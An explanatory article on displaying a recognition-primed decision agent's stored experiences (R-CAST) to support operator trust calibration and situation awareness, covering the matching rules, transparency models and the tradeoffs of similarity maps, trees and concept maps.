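# Visualising an agent's stored experience to support human trust and situation awareness

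## Why would a person need to see what an agent has stored?

Some software agents keep records of past situations, each with the action that worked at the time. When a new situation comes up, they find the most similar record and propose the same action. Each record is called an *experience*, and all the records an agent can draw on make up its *experience store*. The person who works with the agent normally sees its advice but not the store. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried showing the store on the screen as well, in the hope that people will understand the agent better and have better grounds for trusting or doubting it.

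In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, Fan, McNeese and colleagues had officer cadets respond to threats on a map of a simulated city. Each cadet had nine squads and one bomb-disposal team to deal with crowds, insurgents and roadside bombs. Between six and twelve threats were active at any moment, and new reports came in every 5, 10 or 15 seconds. Some cadets had a decision aid that coloured each threat by priority, showed how many squads the threat needed and proposed which squads to send. These cadets could accept or override the advice.

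A person may need to see which stored experience an agent's advice rests on, because the same advice can come from different situations that call for different checks. Suppose the aid tells a cadet to send two squads to a crowd near a school. Under the requirements that the researchers drew up with military experts, a medium-sized crowd with a hostile activist needs two squads, and so does a large crowd without one. A large crowd with a hostile activist needs three. The experiment used this fixed table, but the advice could instead come from the stored situation closest to the present one. *RPD-Enabled Agents Teaming with Humans for Multi-Context Decision Making* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2006) describes an agent that searches its experience in this way. If the closest match is a medium crowd with a hostile activist, the cadet needs to check the crowd's size, which may have grown since the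 last report. One scripted crowd in the simulation grows from 27 people to 49 in seventy seconds, and a crowd counts as large above 35. If the match is a large, peaceful crowd, the cadet needs to check whether anyone hostile has arrived. The cadet can't tell which check is needed from the number of squads alone.

So the same number requires two different checks, and there may be time for only one. A cadet who cannot see the record has to either accept the advice unchecked or redo the whole assessment, which uses up the time the aid should have saved.

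### Awareness of the street and awareness of the agent

To decide well, the cadet needs *situation awareness*. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, adopts the standard definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as a crowd of about thirty people two streets from the school. The second is understanding what that means, for instance that the crowd threatens the school because of who is in it. The third is foreseeing what comes next, such as the crowd merging with another one to the north. Each level builds on the one before. The committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. This finding explains why experimenters test awareness separately from results, though the number of studies does not measure how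 strong the link is.

Besides the street, the cadet has to keep track of the aid: what information it has, how it has classified the situation, and what it will propose if something changes. *Knowledge visualization to enhance human-agent situation awareness within a computational recognition-primed decision system* (Hanratty, Hammeil and colleagues, 2009) makes this distinction for R-CAST, a military decision aid from Pennsylvania State University. The paper separates awareness of the external environment from the fit between the decision maker's mental model and the agent, then applies Endsley's three levels to the knowledge the agent works from. On that reading, a person can perceive which records are in use, understand why one of them matched, and foresee what the agent would do if the match failed. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* adds awareness of teamwork to awareness of the task and of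 the agent.

A cadet can have one of these kinds of awareness and lack another. They may know exactly where every crowd is but not how the aid has interpreted them, or follow the aid's matching closely and miss a crowd on the map. A display of stored experience directly affects awareness of the agent. It can improve awareness of the street only indirectly, for example when a highlighted feature draws the cadet's attention to something they had missed. A busy display could just as easily distract the cadet from the map.

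### Trust, reliance and calibration

A person needs to understand an agent to decide how far to rely on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from *reliance*, which is what the person then does, because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, and people who are confident in themselves but doubt the automation tend to do the job by hand.

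Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See also describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so it is low if an aid goes from excellent to poor and the operator's trust barely shifts. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. An experience store looks most promising for improving specificity. An agent that relies on similar past cases should do well where it has close precedents and badly where it has none, so the sensible level of trust changes from one crowd to the next. A person who sees only the agent's advice has little basis for adjusting their trust accordingly.

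Poorly calibrated trust leads to two kinds of failure, usually called *misuse* and *disuse*, the names Parasuraman and Riley gave them in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

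*Complacency* is the drop in attention that tends to accompany overtrust. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who monitored a reliable automatic system alongside other tasks were poor at catching its failures, while people with no other tasks caught almost all of them. Later experiments with experienced pilots, and with rarer faults, gave the same result. However, this behaviour may be rational rather than complacent, because checking takes time and, if a system seldom fails, it may be reasonable to check it seldom and accept an occasional miss.

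The cadets may have shown something similar. One of their side tasks was marking the important buildings near a target. When the number of threats rose from medium to high, the cadets with an aid missed more buildings, while the all-human teams missed fewer. Fan and colleagues believe that the aided cadets relied too heavily on recommendations that ignored how old the reports were, and nobody had told the cadets about this limitation. This interpretation was made after the fact, but if it is right, showing the matched record would have helped only if the screen also showed the age of the information behind the match.

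Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Their recommendations for designers include showing the automation's past performance, showing how that performance depends on the situation, and revealing intermediate results in a form operators can follow. This comes close to an argument for displaying stored experience, although they present it as tentative guidance from a conceptual model.

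R-CAST's stored experiences also give an incomplete record, because each one, by definition, holds a course of action that worked before. They can show the cadet that two squads once dispersed a crowd like this one, but not how often two squads failed to do so.

### Agent transparency and its three levels

Such a display should provide *agent transparency*. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define this as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model applies Endsley's three levels to the agent. Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory later phrased each level as a plain question in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021). The right-hand column below applies these questions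 to the crowd.

| SAT level | The operator's question | What a stored experience can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current actions and plans | What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? | The goal and the proposed action: protect the school, send two squads |
| 2. Reasoning | Why is the agent doing it? | The past situation that matched, and the features that agreed: medium crowd, hostile activist |
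| 3. Projected outcomes | What should the operator expect to happen? | What should follow if the match is right: the crowd breaks up when the squads arrive |

A display of stored experience mainly serves level 2 of the SAT model. Level 1 doesn't require stored experience, since any decision aid has to show its advice. Stored experience contributes to level 3 through the *expectancy*, the part of a record that describes what should happen next if the agent has recognised the situation correctly. But level 3 also covers the likelihood of success and the uncertainty around the forecast, which a single remembered case doesn't provide.

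Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels are not cumulative, so an interface can offer one without another. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) repeat this point when they restate the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. In the 2014 report, Chen and colleagues suggest that in a time-sensitive situation the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough for a decision. This weakens the case for displaying an experience store to an operator who has only seconds to decide, because it leaves out the level the store serves best.

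The National Academies committee also distinguishes display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives the reasons in retrospect. It believes that people under time pressure will decide mostly from the display, while explanations improve the mental model they bring to the next occasion. Some researchers go further and argue that operators in demanding military settings are too overloaded to review an agent's workings at all, so transparency has to come beforehand in training or afterwards in debriefing. An experience store could be used during a task or in the classroom, since a cadet might take in a single highlighted match at a glance but would need more time to browse the whole store.

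### How experimenters measure the effects

To find out whether such a display works, experimenters need separate measures of awareness, workload, trust and behaviour. The best-known test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the crowds are and which one is about to reach a building, then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. The questions can also be about the agent. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report an experiment that used SAGAT-style questions to test how well people understood a robot's reasoning and predicted its future state.

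Freezing a task to ask questions interrupts the work and makes people answer from memory. *Real-time probes* avoid this by asking questions during the task, with the display still visible, and experimenters may time the answers as well as score them. However, each question adds to the person's workload and may draw their attention to something they would otherwise have missed. Research on R-CAST has used both methods. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) asked SAGAT questions at the end of each ten-minute scenario. *Enhancing situation awareness with visual aids* uses real-time questions to compare two displays.

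Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a session, people rate how much mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration they felt, and how well they think they did. Workload matters because a more transparent interface usually has more to read, and a display that improves awareness may not be worth using if it exhausts the operator.

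In trust questionnaires, people rate their own attitude. For example, in one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants rated their trust in a pasteurisation system on separate scales for different grounds for trust. But attitude can be a poor guide to behaviour. In another experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to detect complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect.

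The most telling measure is therefore what people do with good and bad advice. Chen and colleagues set out the possibilities in the terms of signal detection theory, a way of scoring yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty:

| The agent's advice | The operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | accepts it | Proper use (a hit) |
| Right | overrides it | Disuse (a miss) |
| Wrong | accepts it | Misuse (a false alarm) |
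| Wrong | overrides it and chooses well | Proper disuse (a correct rejection) |
| Wrong | overrides it and chooses badly | Error |

As in the last row, a cadet may be right to doubt the aid and still send the wrong squads, so knowing when to overrule an agent is not enough.

A higher trust score is not by itself a good result. Suppose, as an invented example, that an aid gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right. One operator trusts it completely, accepts everything and makes 80 good decisions. Another accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 5 of the wrong ones, and replaces the other 15 wrong ones with something better. The second operator makes 91 good decisions but would probably report less trust. A display that moved the second operator towards the first would raise the trust score but lead to fewer good decisions. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater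 trust". Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because seeing more of an unreliable agent should make people trust it less.

Displays can also raise trust for reasons unrelated to the agent's quality. Lee and See review studies in which more realistic images made people rely more on a target-finding aid, and in which pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. They connect this with a broader finding that specific instances and vivid images stir feelings more strongly than abstract figures do. An experience store is made of specific instances, so a record of one crowd that two squads dispersed may persuade a cadet more than a success rate would, even if it is a poor match for the current situation. Chen cites a 2021 experiment as evidence that forecasts (level 3 information) may also lead people to overtrust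 an unreliable agent.

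## How does an agent store past situations and choose between them?

R-CAST's design comes from research on firefighters. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire officers choose between options with only seconds to act. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's own company, ShadowBox Training, reports that the first fire chief he interviewed said he didn't make decisions. The chief said he just followed protocol, then admitted that it wasn't written down.

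Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. The officers rarely saw these as choices, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative, such as something a novice might try. The officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of the 156 points, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

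Klein and colleagues named this the *recognition-primed decision model*. An officer who recognises a situation knows at once which features (*cues*) deserve attention, which goals make sense, what should happen next (the *expectancies*), and which action usually works. If the action seems doubtful, the officer imagines carrying it out, and then adopts it, adjusts it or moves on to another. Klein (2008) describes the model as a blend of intuition and analysis. Matching alone would be too risky because it sometimes brings up a flawed option, and a full analysis would take so long that the fire would get out of control.

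One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness, pictured his crew turning her over to strap it on, and saw that this would put everyone in danger. He rejected a second standard device for similar reasons, failed to think of a new way to use it, and settled on a ladder belt, all in under a minute. He never compared two options with each other. The belt was too big and the woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her.

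An officer finds out that they have misread a situation when events don't match their expectancies. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues believe he was reacting to a mismatch between what he observed and how such fires normally behave.

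These findings depend on officers' memories and on the researchers' judgement of how each decision was made, and nobody formally tested whether two coders would agree. But other researchers have since replicated them. Klein puts the share of recognition-primed decisions at 80% to 90%, while Fan and colleagues give a figure of over 95% when introducing R-CAST, citing one of Klein's books. The quality of recognition depends on the experience behind it. Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. The same should hold for a program whose stored experience comes from people.

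### What one experience contains

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2005), in *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration*, turned the model into a program. They write an experience as a tuple, which is a list with a fixed set of parts:

e = ⟨C, G, E, A⟩

C stands for the cues, G for the goals, E for the expectancies and A for the names of ready-made action plans. The cues, goals and expectancies are *predicates*, statements that are true or false of particular things, such as "this unit is an enemy". The agent also keeps its current beliefs about the world as predicates, in a separate *knowledge base*, so it can test a cue by looking it up there.

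The papers on the simulated city give an example, labelled e26, about two crowds:

| Part of e26 | How it is written | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Close_enough ?crowd1 ?crowd2 | Two crowds are near each other |
| Expectancy | Move_closer ?crowd1 ?crowd2 | They should keep approaching |
| Anomaly | Move_away ?crowd1 ?crowd2 | If they separate instead, stop the action |
| Goal | peacekeeping yes | The action serves the peacekeeping mission |
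| Action | Alert_converged_threat | Warn that two threats are becoming one |

The question marks indicate variables, so e26 applies to any two crowds. It has no date or place. Although its designers call it an experience, it is closer to a general pattern than to a memory of a specific event.

This is consistent with the firefighters' decisions, only three of which, out of 156, drew on a specific past incident. In one of these, an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another billboard falling, and had the onlookers moved back. Most of the officers' other experiences had merged into prototypes, such as the typical house fire. So a person who looks up the experience behind R-CAST's advice learns what the agent treats as typical, but doesn't get a specific past case to compare in detail with the current situation.

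### From a new situation to an action

When a decision comes up, R-CAST goes through six steps:

1. *Situation analysis.* The agent compares the situation with the cues used in each part of its experience store and picks the part that fits. If none fits, it looks for another agent with the right expertise and hands over the task.
2. *Investigation.* It tries to fill in missing information about the cues. It might send a helicopter to scout or ask a teammate, and teammates who know what it needs can also volunteer information.
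3. *Feature matching.* It goes through the experiences in the chosen part of the store and tests their cues against its knowledge base. The experience with the most satisfied cues wins.
4. *Evaluation.* It checks whether the plan's preconditions hold. Then it adds the plan's effects to its knowledge base, as if they had already happened, and checks whether the goals become true. If the plan fails either check, the agent goes back to matching.
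5. *Implementation.* It carries out the plan together with its teammates.
6. *Expectancy monitoring.* From the moment of recognition until the plan is complete, it compares events with the expectancies.

The fourth step replaces the officer's mental simulation with a much simpler process. An officer can imagine a strap hurting someone's back even if nobody has mentioned that risk, but R-CAST can only use effects that someone has written into the plan or that follow from R-CAST's rules.

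Investigation and matching overlap. *On Shared Situation Awareness for Supporting Human Decision-Making Teams* (Fan, Sun and Yen, 2005) describes the investigation as an anytime algorithm, meaning that the agent can stop at any point, match using what it knows so far, and improve the result as more reports come in. The agent always has something to recommend, which suits decisions under time pressure. However, an operator who sees only the recommendation can't tell whether it is based on a thorough investigation or on the first two facts to arrive.

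How the agent responds to a failed expectancy depends on how important the expectancy was. If a crucial one fails, the agent has badly misread the situation, and it searches that whole part of the store again. If a lesser one fails, what the agent has done so far may still make sense, so it looks only at additional cues related to the failure and adjusts the rest of the plan. In one test, R-CAST was moving a tank to attack an enemy approaching an airport. The enemy turned away, the agent's human partner reported the change by pressing a button, and the agent called off the attack.

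If no experience fits, the agent turns to *story building*, an attempt to explain the situation from scratch. *Agent-Based Collaborative Recognition-Primed Decision-Making* (Yen, Fan and colleagues, 2013), a patent on the design, gives the human user a large part in this. The agent displays the situation, and the user can suggest new cues, link pieces of information or say what ought to happen next. The team then tests each hypothesis by working out what should already have happened if it were true, what should be happening now and what should happen soon. Any mismatch with these expectations counts against the hypothesis.

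### How the matching rule can decide the advice

The rule in the third step, that the most satisfied cues win, can determine the advice by itself. Here is an invented example with five yes-or-no cues:

1. A crowd is near a school.
2. It includes a hostile activist.
3. There is a second crowd nearby.
4. The second crowd is large.
5. The two crowds are moving together.

Cues 1 to 4 hold now, and cue 5 does not. The store contains three experiences:

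| Experience | Action | Cues needed | Cues satisfied | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disperse the crowd at the school | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 100% |
| B | Put squads between the two crowds | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 75% |
| C | Warn that the crowds will merge | 3, 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

R-CAST's rule counts satisfied cues, so it picks B, which has three, over A, which has two, and C, which has one. A rule based on the share of cues satisfied would pick A, because all of A's cues are satisfied. Under the counting rule, the operator would be advised to send squads between two crowds that aren't moving together, because B has a longer list of cues. An operator who sees only the advice cannot know that the choice depended on the rule, and would naturally assume that the facts decided it.

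Counting the cues that match favours experiences with many cues, because they have more chances to score. Using the share of cues that match wouldn't solve the problem, because it favours experiences with few cues. An experience with a single cue would score 100% whenever that cue held, however little information the cue gave about the situation.

Both rules also treat all cues as equally important. In their work on shared awareness, Fan and colleagues let the human partner adjust the weight of a cue. If the operator in the example made the hostile activist count three times as much as any other cue, A would score 4 and B would still score 3. But the operator would first need to see that the agent had chosen B, and which cues led to that choice.

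A simple count also fails to distinguish a false cue from one that nobody has checked, since it gives credit to neither. Suppose cue 5 failed only because no report on the crowds' movements had come in. B might then still be right, and the operator's best move would be to find out where the crowds were heading.

### Decision spaces, trees and anchors

R-CAST divides its experiences into *decision spaces*, each for one type of decision, so it doesn't search them all at once. Decisions are of the same type if they require the same knowledge, such as the same set of cues. Within a space, related experiences form an *experience tree*. For the simulated city, Fan and colleagues made three trees, covering combat (insurgents), peacekeeping (crowds) and humanitarian work (roadside bombs). When the reports change from crowds to insurgents, the agent saves its position in the peacekeeping tree and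 switches to the combat tree.

This narrows the search, but it makes the first step of the cycle riskier. If the agent picks the wrong decision space, it never compares the situation with the experience that would have fitted. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say agents need a way to recover from a wrong choice.

General experiences are at the top of a tree and more specific ones are further down. In formal terms, experience *j* refines experience *i* if it considers all of *i*'s cues, and usually some more:

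eᵢ ⊑ eⱼ if and only if Cᵢ ⊆ Cⱼ

A stricter version also requires that both experiences have the same goals and that *j*'s plan begins with *i*'s plan. An agent that has started on the general plan can then switch to the specific one without undoing anything. One experience can refine two others, so the structure is not always strictly a tree.

By this definition, a specific experience includes every cue of the general one above it, so its count under the counting rule can never be lower. If all of its extra cues are false, the two experiences tie, even though only the general one describes the situation correctly.

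The agent starts at the top of the tree and works its way down as information comes in. It marks the experiences it considers closest to the present situation with *recognition anchors*, which can be on several branches. The agent uses each anchor to decide which cues and expectancies to check next. In an invented example, the top experience covers any crowd near a school, the one below it adds a hostile activist, and the one below that adds a second crowd approaching. Once the agent has learned of the activist and the second crowd, its anchor is on the third experience.

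If the second crowd then turns back, the agent *backtracks* by moving up from the anchor to the more general experience and looking for a better solution from there. This way, it doesn't have to match every experience again. Backtracking should work well if the agent was right about the overall situation but wrong about a detail. If it was wrong about the overall situation, the right experience may be on another branch, and the agent would need to search the whole decision space to find it.

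Agents can share the positions of their anchors as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each experience in the tree. A teammate that receives the string can work out what information would be useful to the sender and send it. Human teammates need the tree drawn in a more readable form.

### How this relates to case-based reasoning

In *case-based reasoning*, a program solves a new problem by reusing the solution to a similar old one. In the classic description, *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), the program retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises the solution if necessary, and retains the result as a new case. R-CAST does roughly the same when it matches an experience, adopts its plan, checks the plan and later adds to its store.

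Yen and colleagues see three differences between case-based reasoning and the recognition-primed decision model. Case-based reasoning can use cases of any kind, while the recognition-primed model uses only past decisions, so they suggest that the model could count as a subfield of case-based reasoning. Research on case-based reasoning centres on storing and retrieving cases, whereas research on recognition-primed decisions focuses more on how a recognition improves as information arrives. A recognition-primed system must also account for time pressure, which is optional for a case-based system.

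These are mostly differences of emphasis, and the R-CAST researchers concede there is no clear line between the two processes. For someone inspecting the store, it probably matters more whether a record describes one solved problem or a general pattern like e26. They can compare a solved problem with the present one in detail, including details the program ignored when it made the match.

### Where the experiences come from

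In 2005, the researchers had people play the roles in test scenarios and drew experiences from these sessions. For the simulated city, they first watched ten teams without agents and encoded what they learned as experiences. Eight of the teams were made up of cadets and two of officers from the cadets' training programme. Three domain experts also helped define the actions and the rules for ranking threats.

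The stored experience is only as expert as the people who supplied it. Fan and colleagues admit that cadets are usually near the bottom of the expertise hierarchy, but argue that they count as experts for this task because the two officer teams were not the best of the ten. Two teams are weak evidence, and the result could equally mean that expertise made little difference to the task. The fire officers, by contrast, all had at least 12 years' experience. An operator who sees the word "experience" on a screen may assume that it reflects a veteran's judgement when it comes from another cadet.

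The store can also change with use. If the agent adapts a plan and the new version works, it can update the experience the plan came from. Human partners can add experiences, refine existing ones and suggest expectancies the agent had neglected. An explanation worked out through story building starts as a "pseudo-experience". The agent must ask its human partner to approve the cues, goals, expectancies and actions, and it stores the pseudo-experience as a valid experience only after the plan has worked.

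### How the store can mislead

One danger is that the store may contain nothing close to the current situation. The counting rule selects the best match available, even if it is a poor one. If no experience has more than one satisfied cue, the agent uses one with a single satisfied cue, unless the designers or the operator have set a minimum. People's experience has gaps too. The officer at the overpass realised afterwards that he could have secured the woman with a rope around her wrists, but he hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer saw ropes as a main rescue tool.

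An experience can also contain the wrong cues, or too few. The only cue in e26 is that two crowds are close together, so it would match two peaceful processions as readily as two hostile mobs. Simplified cues lose information. A crowd-size cue, for example, treats 11 and 35 people as the same but separates 35 from 36. Some expertise is hard to write down. One officer in the fire study ordered his crew off a roof because it felt spongy, and Klein and colleagues say there is no way to describe that feeling to someone who hasn't learned to recognise it. An agent could use such a cue only if a person on the roof reported it.

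Finally, experiences and facts can both go out of date. R-CAST's knowledge base can drop a fact after a set time, which depends on the type of information. Experience e26 has no such time limit, so it would keep matching even if the crowds had learned how the squads respond and changed their behaviour. Because reports arrive only at intervals, the agent could also judge two crowds "close enough" after they had moved apart.

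Someone who can see the matched experience might catch some of these faults. For example, they might notice that e26 does not account for who is in the crowds, or that the crowds on the map are no longer close together. A missing experience is harder to notice because there is no record of it to look at.

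## How can a store of experiences be drawn on a screen?

R-CAST keeps its experiences as lists of logical statements, which an operator under time pressure can't read through. A designer has to present them visually, and every kind of display leaves something out. A map can show how closely each experience resembles the present situation, but not which cues the two share. A table shows the shared cues but makes it harder to take in the whole store.

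The invented crowd example used to explain R-CAST's matching rule helps to compare them. In that example, there is a crowd near a school (cue 1), a hostile activist is in it (cue 2), a second crowd is nearby (cue 3), and that second crowd is large (cue 4). The two crowds are not moving together, so cue 5 does not hold. R-CAST picks experience B, which needs cues 1, 3, 4 and 5, over experience A, which needs cues 1 and 2, and experience C, which needs cues 3 and 5.

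### A map of similarity

On a similarity map, each experience is a dot, and similar experiences are close together. The present situation is another dot, so the viewer can see which experiences are most like it. Lee and Vickers, in *Psychological Approaches to Data Visualisation*, base a general framework for data displays on similarity and argue that designers should take account of how people perceive and think. *Leveraging visualization to improve sensemaking within a computational RPD model* (2009) proposes a display for R-CAST that combines "aggregated similarity measures" with a hybrid technique for dimension reduction, which reduces many features to two or three dimensions.

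To draw such a map, the designer first needs a number for how different two experiences are. A common choice for lists of cues is the *Jaccard distance*:

δ(X, Y) = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Here |X ∩ Y| is the number of cues that X and Y share, and |X ∪ Y| is the number that appear in at least one of them. The distance is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they share no cues. The list for the present situation contains the cues that hold now, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

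| Pair | Cues shared | Cues in either | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation and B | 3 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Situation and A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Situation and C | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0 | 4 | 1.0 |

The map places B closest to the situation, although A fits completely. The Jaccard distance increases with every fact about the situation that an experience leaves out, and A leaves out the second crowd. If a scout now reports that the crowds are moving together after all, B's distance from the situation falls to 0.2, as it should. But A's distance rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the report contradicts nothing in A.

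A designer could instead measure the share of an experience's cues that hold, which would put A at distance 0. However, this measure depends on the direction of comparison, because all of A's cues hold in the situation but only half of the situation's cues appear in A. Two dots on a screen have only one distance between them, so an ordinary map can't show both figures.

The distances on the map can also conflict with the agent's choice. R-CAST counts satisfied cues, as Fan and colleagues describe, and ignores how many fail. Suppose experience D has seven cues, of which 1, 3 and 4 hold and the other four don't. R-CAST ranks D above A, by three cues to two. On the map, D is 0.63 from the situation and A is 0.5, so the agent appears to skip a closer experience. An operator might take this for a malfunction, when the map and the agent are using different rules. At the least, the designer should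 mark the agent's choice clearly, so that operators don't have to infer it from the distances.

Experiences also contain goals and expectancies. A simple way to aggregate the three is a weighted average of their separate distances:

δ = w₁ δ(cues) + w₂ δ(goals) + w₃ δ(expectancies), where the weights add up to 1

Suppose A and B have the same goal and entirely different expectancies. Their distances are then 0.8 for cues, 0 for goals and 1 for expectancies. The overall distance is 0.68 with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but 0.6 with equal weights. The designer's choice of weights therefore moves the dots, and viewers can't tell this from the map. The present situation's expectancies lie in the future, so its distance from each experience has to depend mostly on cues.

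### What a flat map distorts

The designer then has to turn the distances into positions. *Multidimensional scaling* does this by moving the dots around until the distances on the screen match the calculated ones as closely as possible. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is called *stress*:

stress = √[ Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

In this formula, δᵢⱼ is the calculated distance between items *i* and *j*, dᵢⱼ is their distance on the screen, and the sums cover every pair. A stress of 0 means the map reproduces all the distances exactly.

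The crowd example fits on a flat screen almost perfectly. Five of the six distances can be exact, while A and C end up 0.975 apart instead of 1, for a stress of about 0.015. So B is the nearest experience under the distance measure too, not just on the screen. Low stress shows only that the map matches the distance measure, which may itself rank the wrong experience as nearest.

Other stores don't fit as well. If four experiences have no cues in common, each is at distance 1 from the other three. Three dots can all be 1 apart, in a triangle with equal sides, but there is nowhere on a flat screen to put the fourth. A square with sides of 1 gets four of the six distances right and puts the two diagonal pairs 1.41 apart:

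stress = √[ 2 × (1.41 − 1)² / (4 × 1² + 2 × 1.41²) ] ≈ 0.21

Shrinking the square to sides of 0.88 reduces the stress to about 0.17 but makes all six distances wrong. With either square, a viewer would think the experiences at opposite corners differ more than those along a side, when all pairs are equally different. The problem gets worse as the store grows, since ten experiences with no cues in common would need nine dimensions. It would probably affect R-CAST, because experiences about crowds, insurgents and roadside bombs are likely to share few cues.

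Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, prioritise keeping each dot close to its nearest neighbours and allow larger errors elsewhere. They often produce neat clusters that are easy to read too much into. A wide gap between two clusters doesn't reliably mean that they are very different, and a large cluster isn't necessarily more varied than a small one. Changing the settings can break a continuous spread into clumps, which an operator might mistake for distinct types of situation. A different random starting point can rearrange the whole map. *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a user study in a doctoral thesis, calls for more research on how well these pictures help people perceive the structure of the data.

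A live display must also update as events happen. Standard t-SNE has no built-in way to add a dot to a finished map, so the program would have to run again, which might move every dot. It seems better to fix the stored experiences in place and move only the dot for the present situation, even if this increases the stress.

The operator would also be looking at two maps with different meanings of "close". Two dots close together on the city map are crowds a few streets apart, while on the similarity map they are situations with many cues in common. The maps should look different enough that nobody confuses them under pressure.

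### Trees and process charts

R-CAST already arranges its experiences in trees and marks the closest ones with recognition anchors. Drawing the tree with its anchors highlighted would show how specific the agent's recognition is, which related experiences it has passed over, and where in the tree it would return if events contradicted its expectancies.

In the crowd example, both of C's cues are also cues of B, so B is a more specific version of C and belongs below it. A is on a separate branch. The tree shows that B's failed cue, the crowds moving together, comes from C, where it is one of only two cues. This is a better reason to doubt B than the failure of one cue in four, because it casts doubt on the whole branch. The similarity map wouldn't show this, since it puts B and C 0.5 apart, the same distance as between A and the present situation.

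A tree can mislead in other ways. An anchor far down the tree looks like a confident recognition, even though under the counting rule a specific experience can never score lower than the general one above it. Neighbouring branches look related, although their order has no meaning. Where one experience refines two others, the drawing needs either crossing lines or a duplicate. If the screen shows only one tree, the operator may not realise that the agent has picked the wrong type of decision. Small, collapsed versions of the other trees would at least remind the operator that they exist.

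A tree could also show how much each cue contributed. North's *Visualizing Decision-making Behaviours in Agent-based Autonomous Spacecraft* describes a NASA prototype for human analysts that combines decision trees with weights of evidence, numbers that measure how strongly an observation favours one conclusion over another. Similar numbers on the branches of an experience tree would let a viewer distinguish a deep anchor that rests on strong evidence from one that rests on several weak cues. But R-CAST's basic matching rule has no such numbers, so someone would have to estimate them.

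As Fan and colleagues describe R-CAST, the agent used its anchors only for internal reasoning. Its human partner saw a chart of the decision process, with steps such as collecting information, recognising the situation and monitoring expectancies, and could use the chart to intervene. In one example, the agent expects two crowds to stay in separate areas, but they start to merge, so it decides to adapt its plan. Its partner can overrule this and have it collect more information and start a new round of recognition. A process chart makes it easier to intervene at the right moment, but it doesn't help the partner judge whether the matched experience is a good one.

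### Concept maps and networks

A concept map consists of labelled boxes joined by labelled arrows. Each arrow and the two boxes it joins form a short statement, such as "activist → leads → crowd". *Utilizing Concept Maps to Improve Human-Agent Collaboration Within a Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2007) explores the use of concept maps with R-CAST.

Concept maps seem best suited to showing the knowledge behind a cue. In R-CAST, a cue can be the conclusion of a chain of inferences that starts with simple reports. A threat to a school, for example, may depend on how large a crowd is, who is in it and how close it has come. Fan and colleagues also give the example of a rule that links the density of shipping in an area to geopolitical cost. The agent can use such a rule both to match an experience and to judge a plan. An operator who follows the map's arrows backwards might find that a recognition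 depends on one database entry that classifies an activist as hostile.

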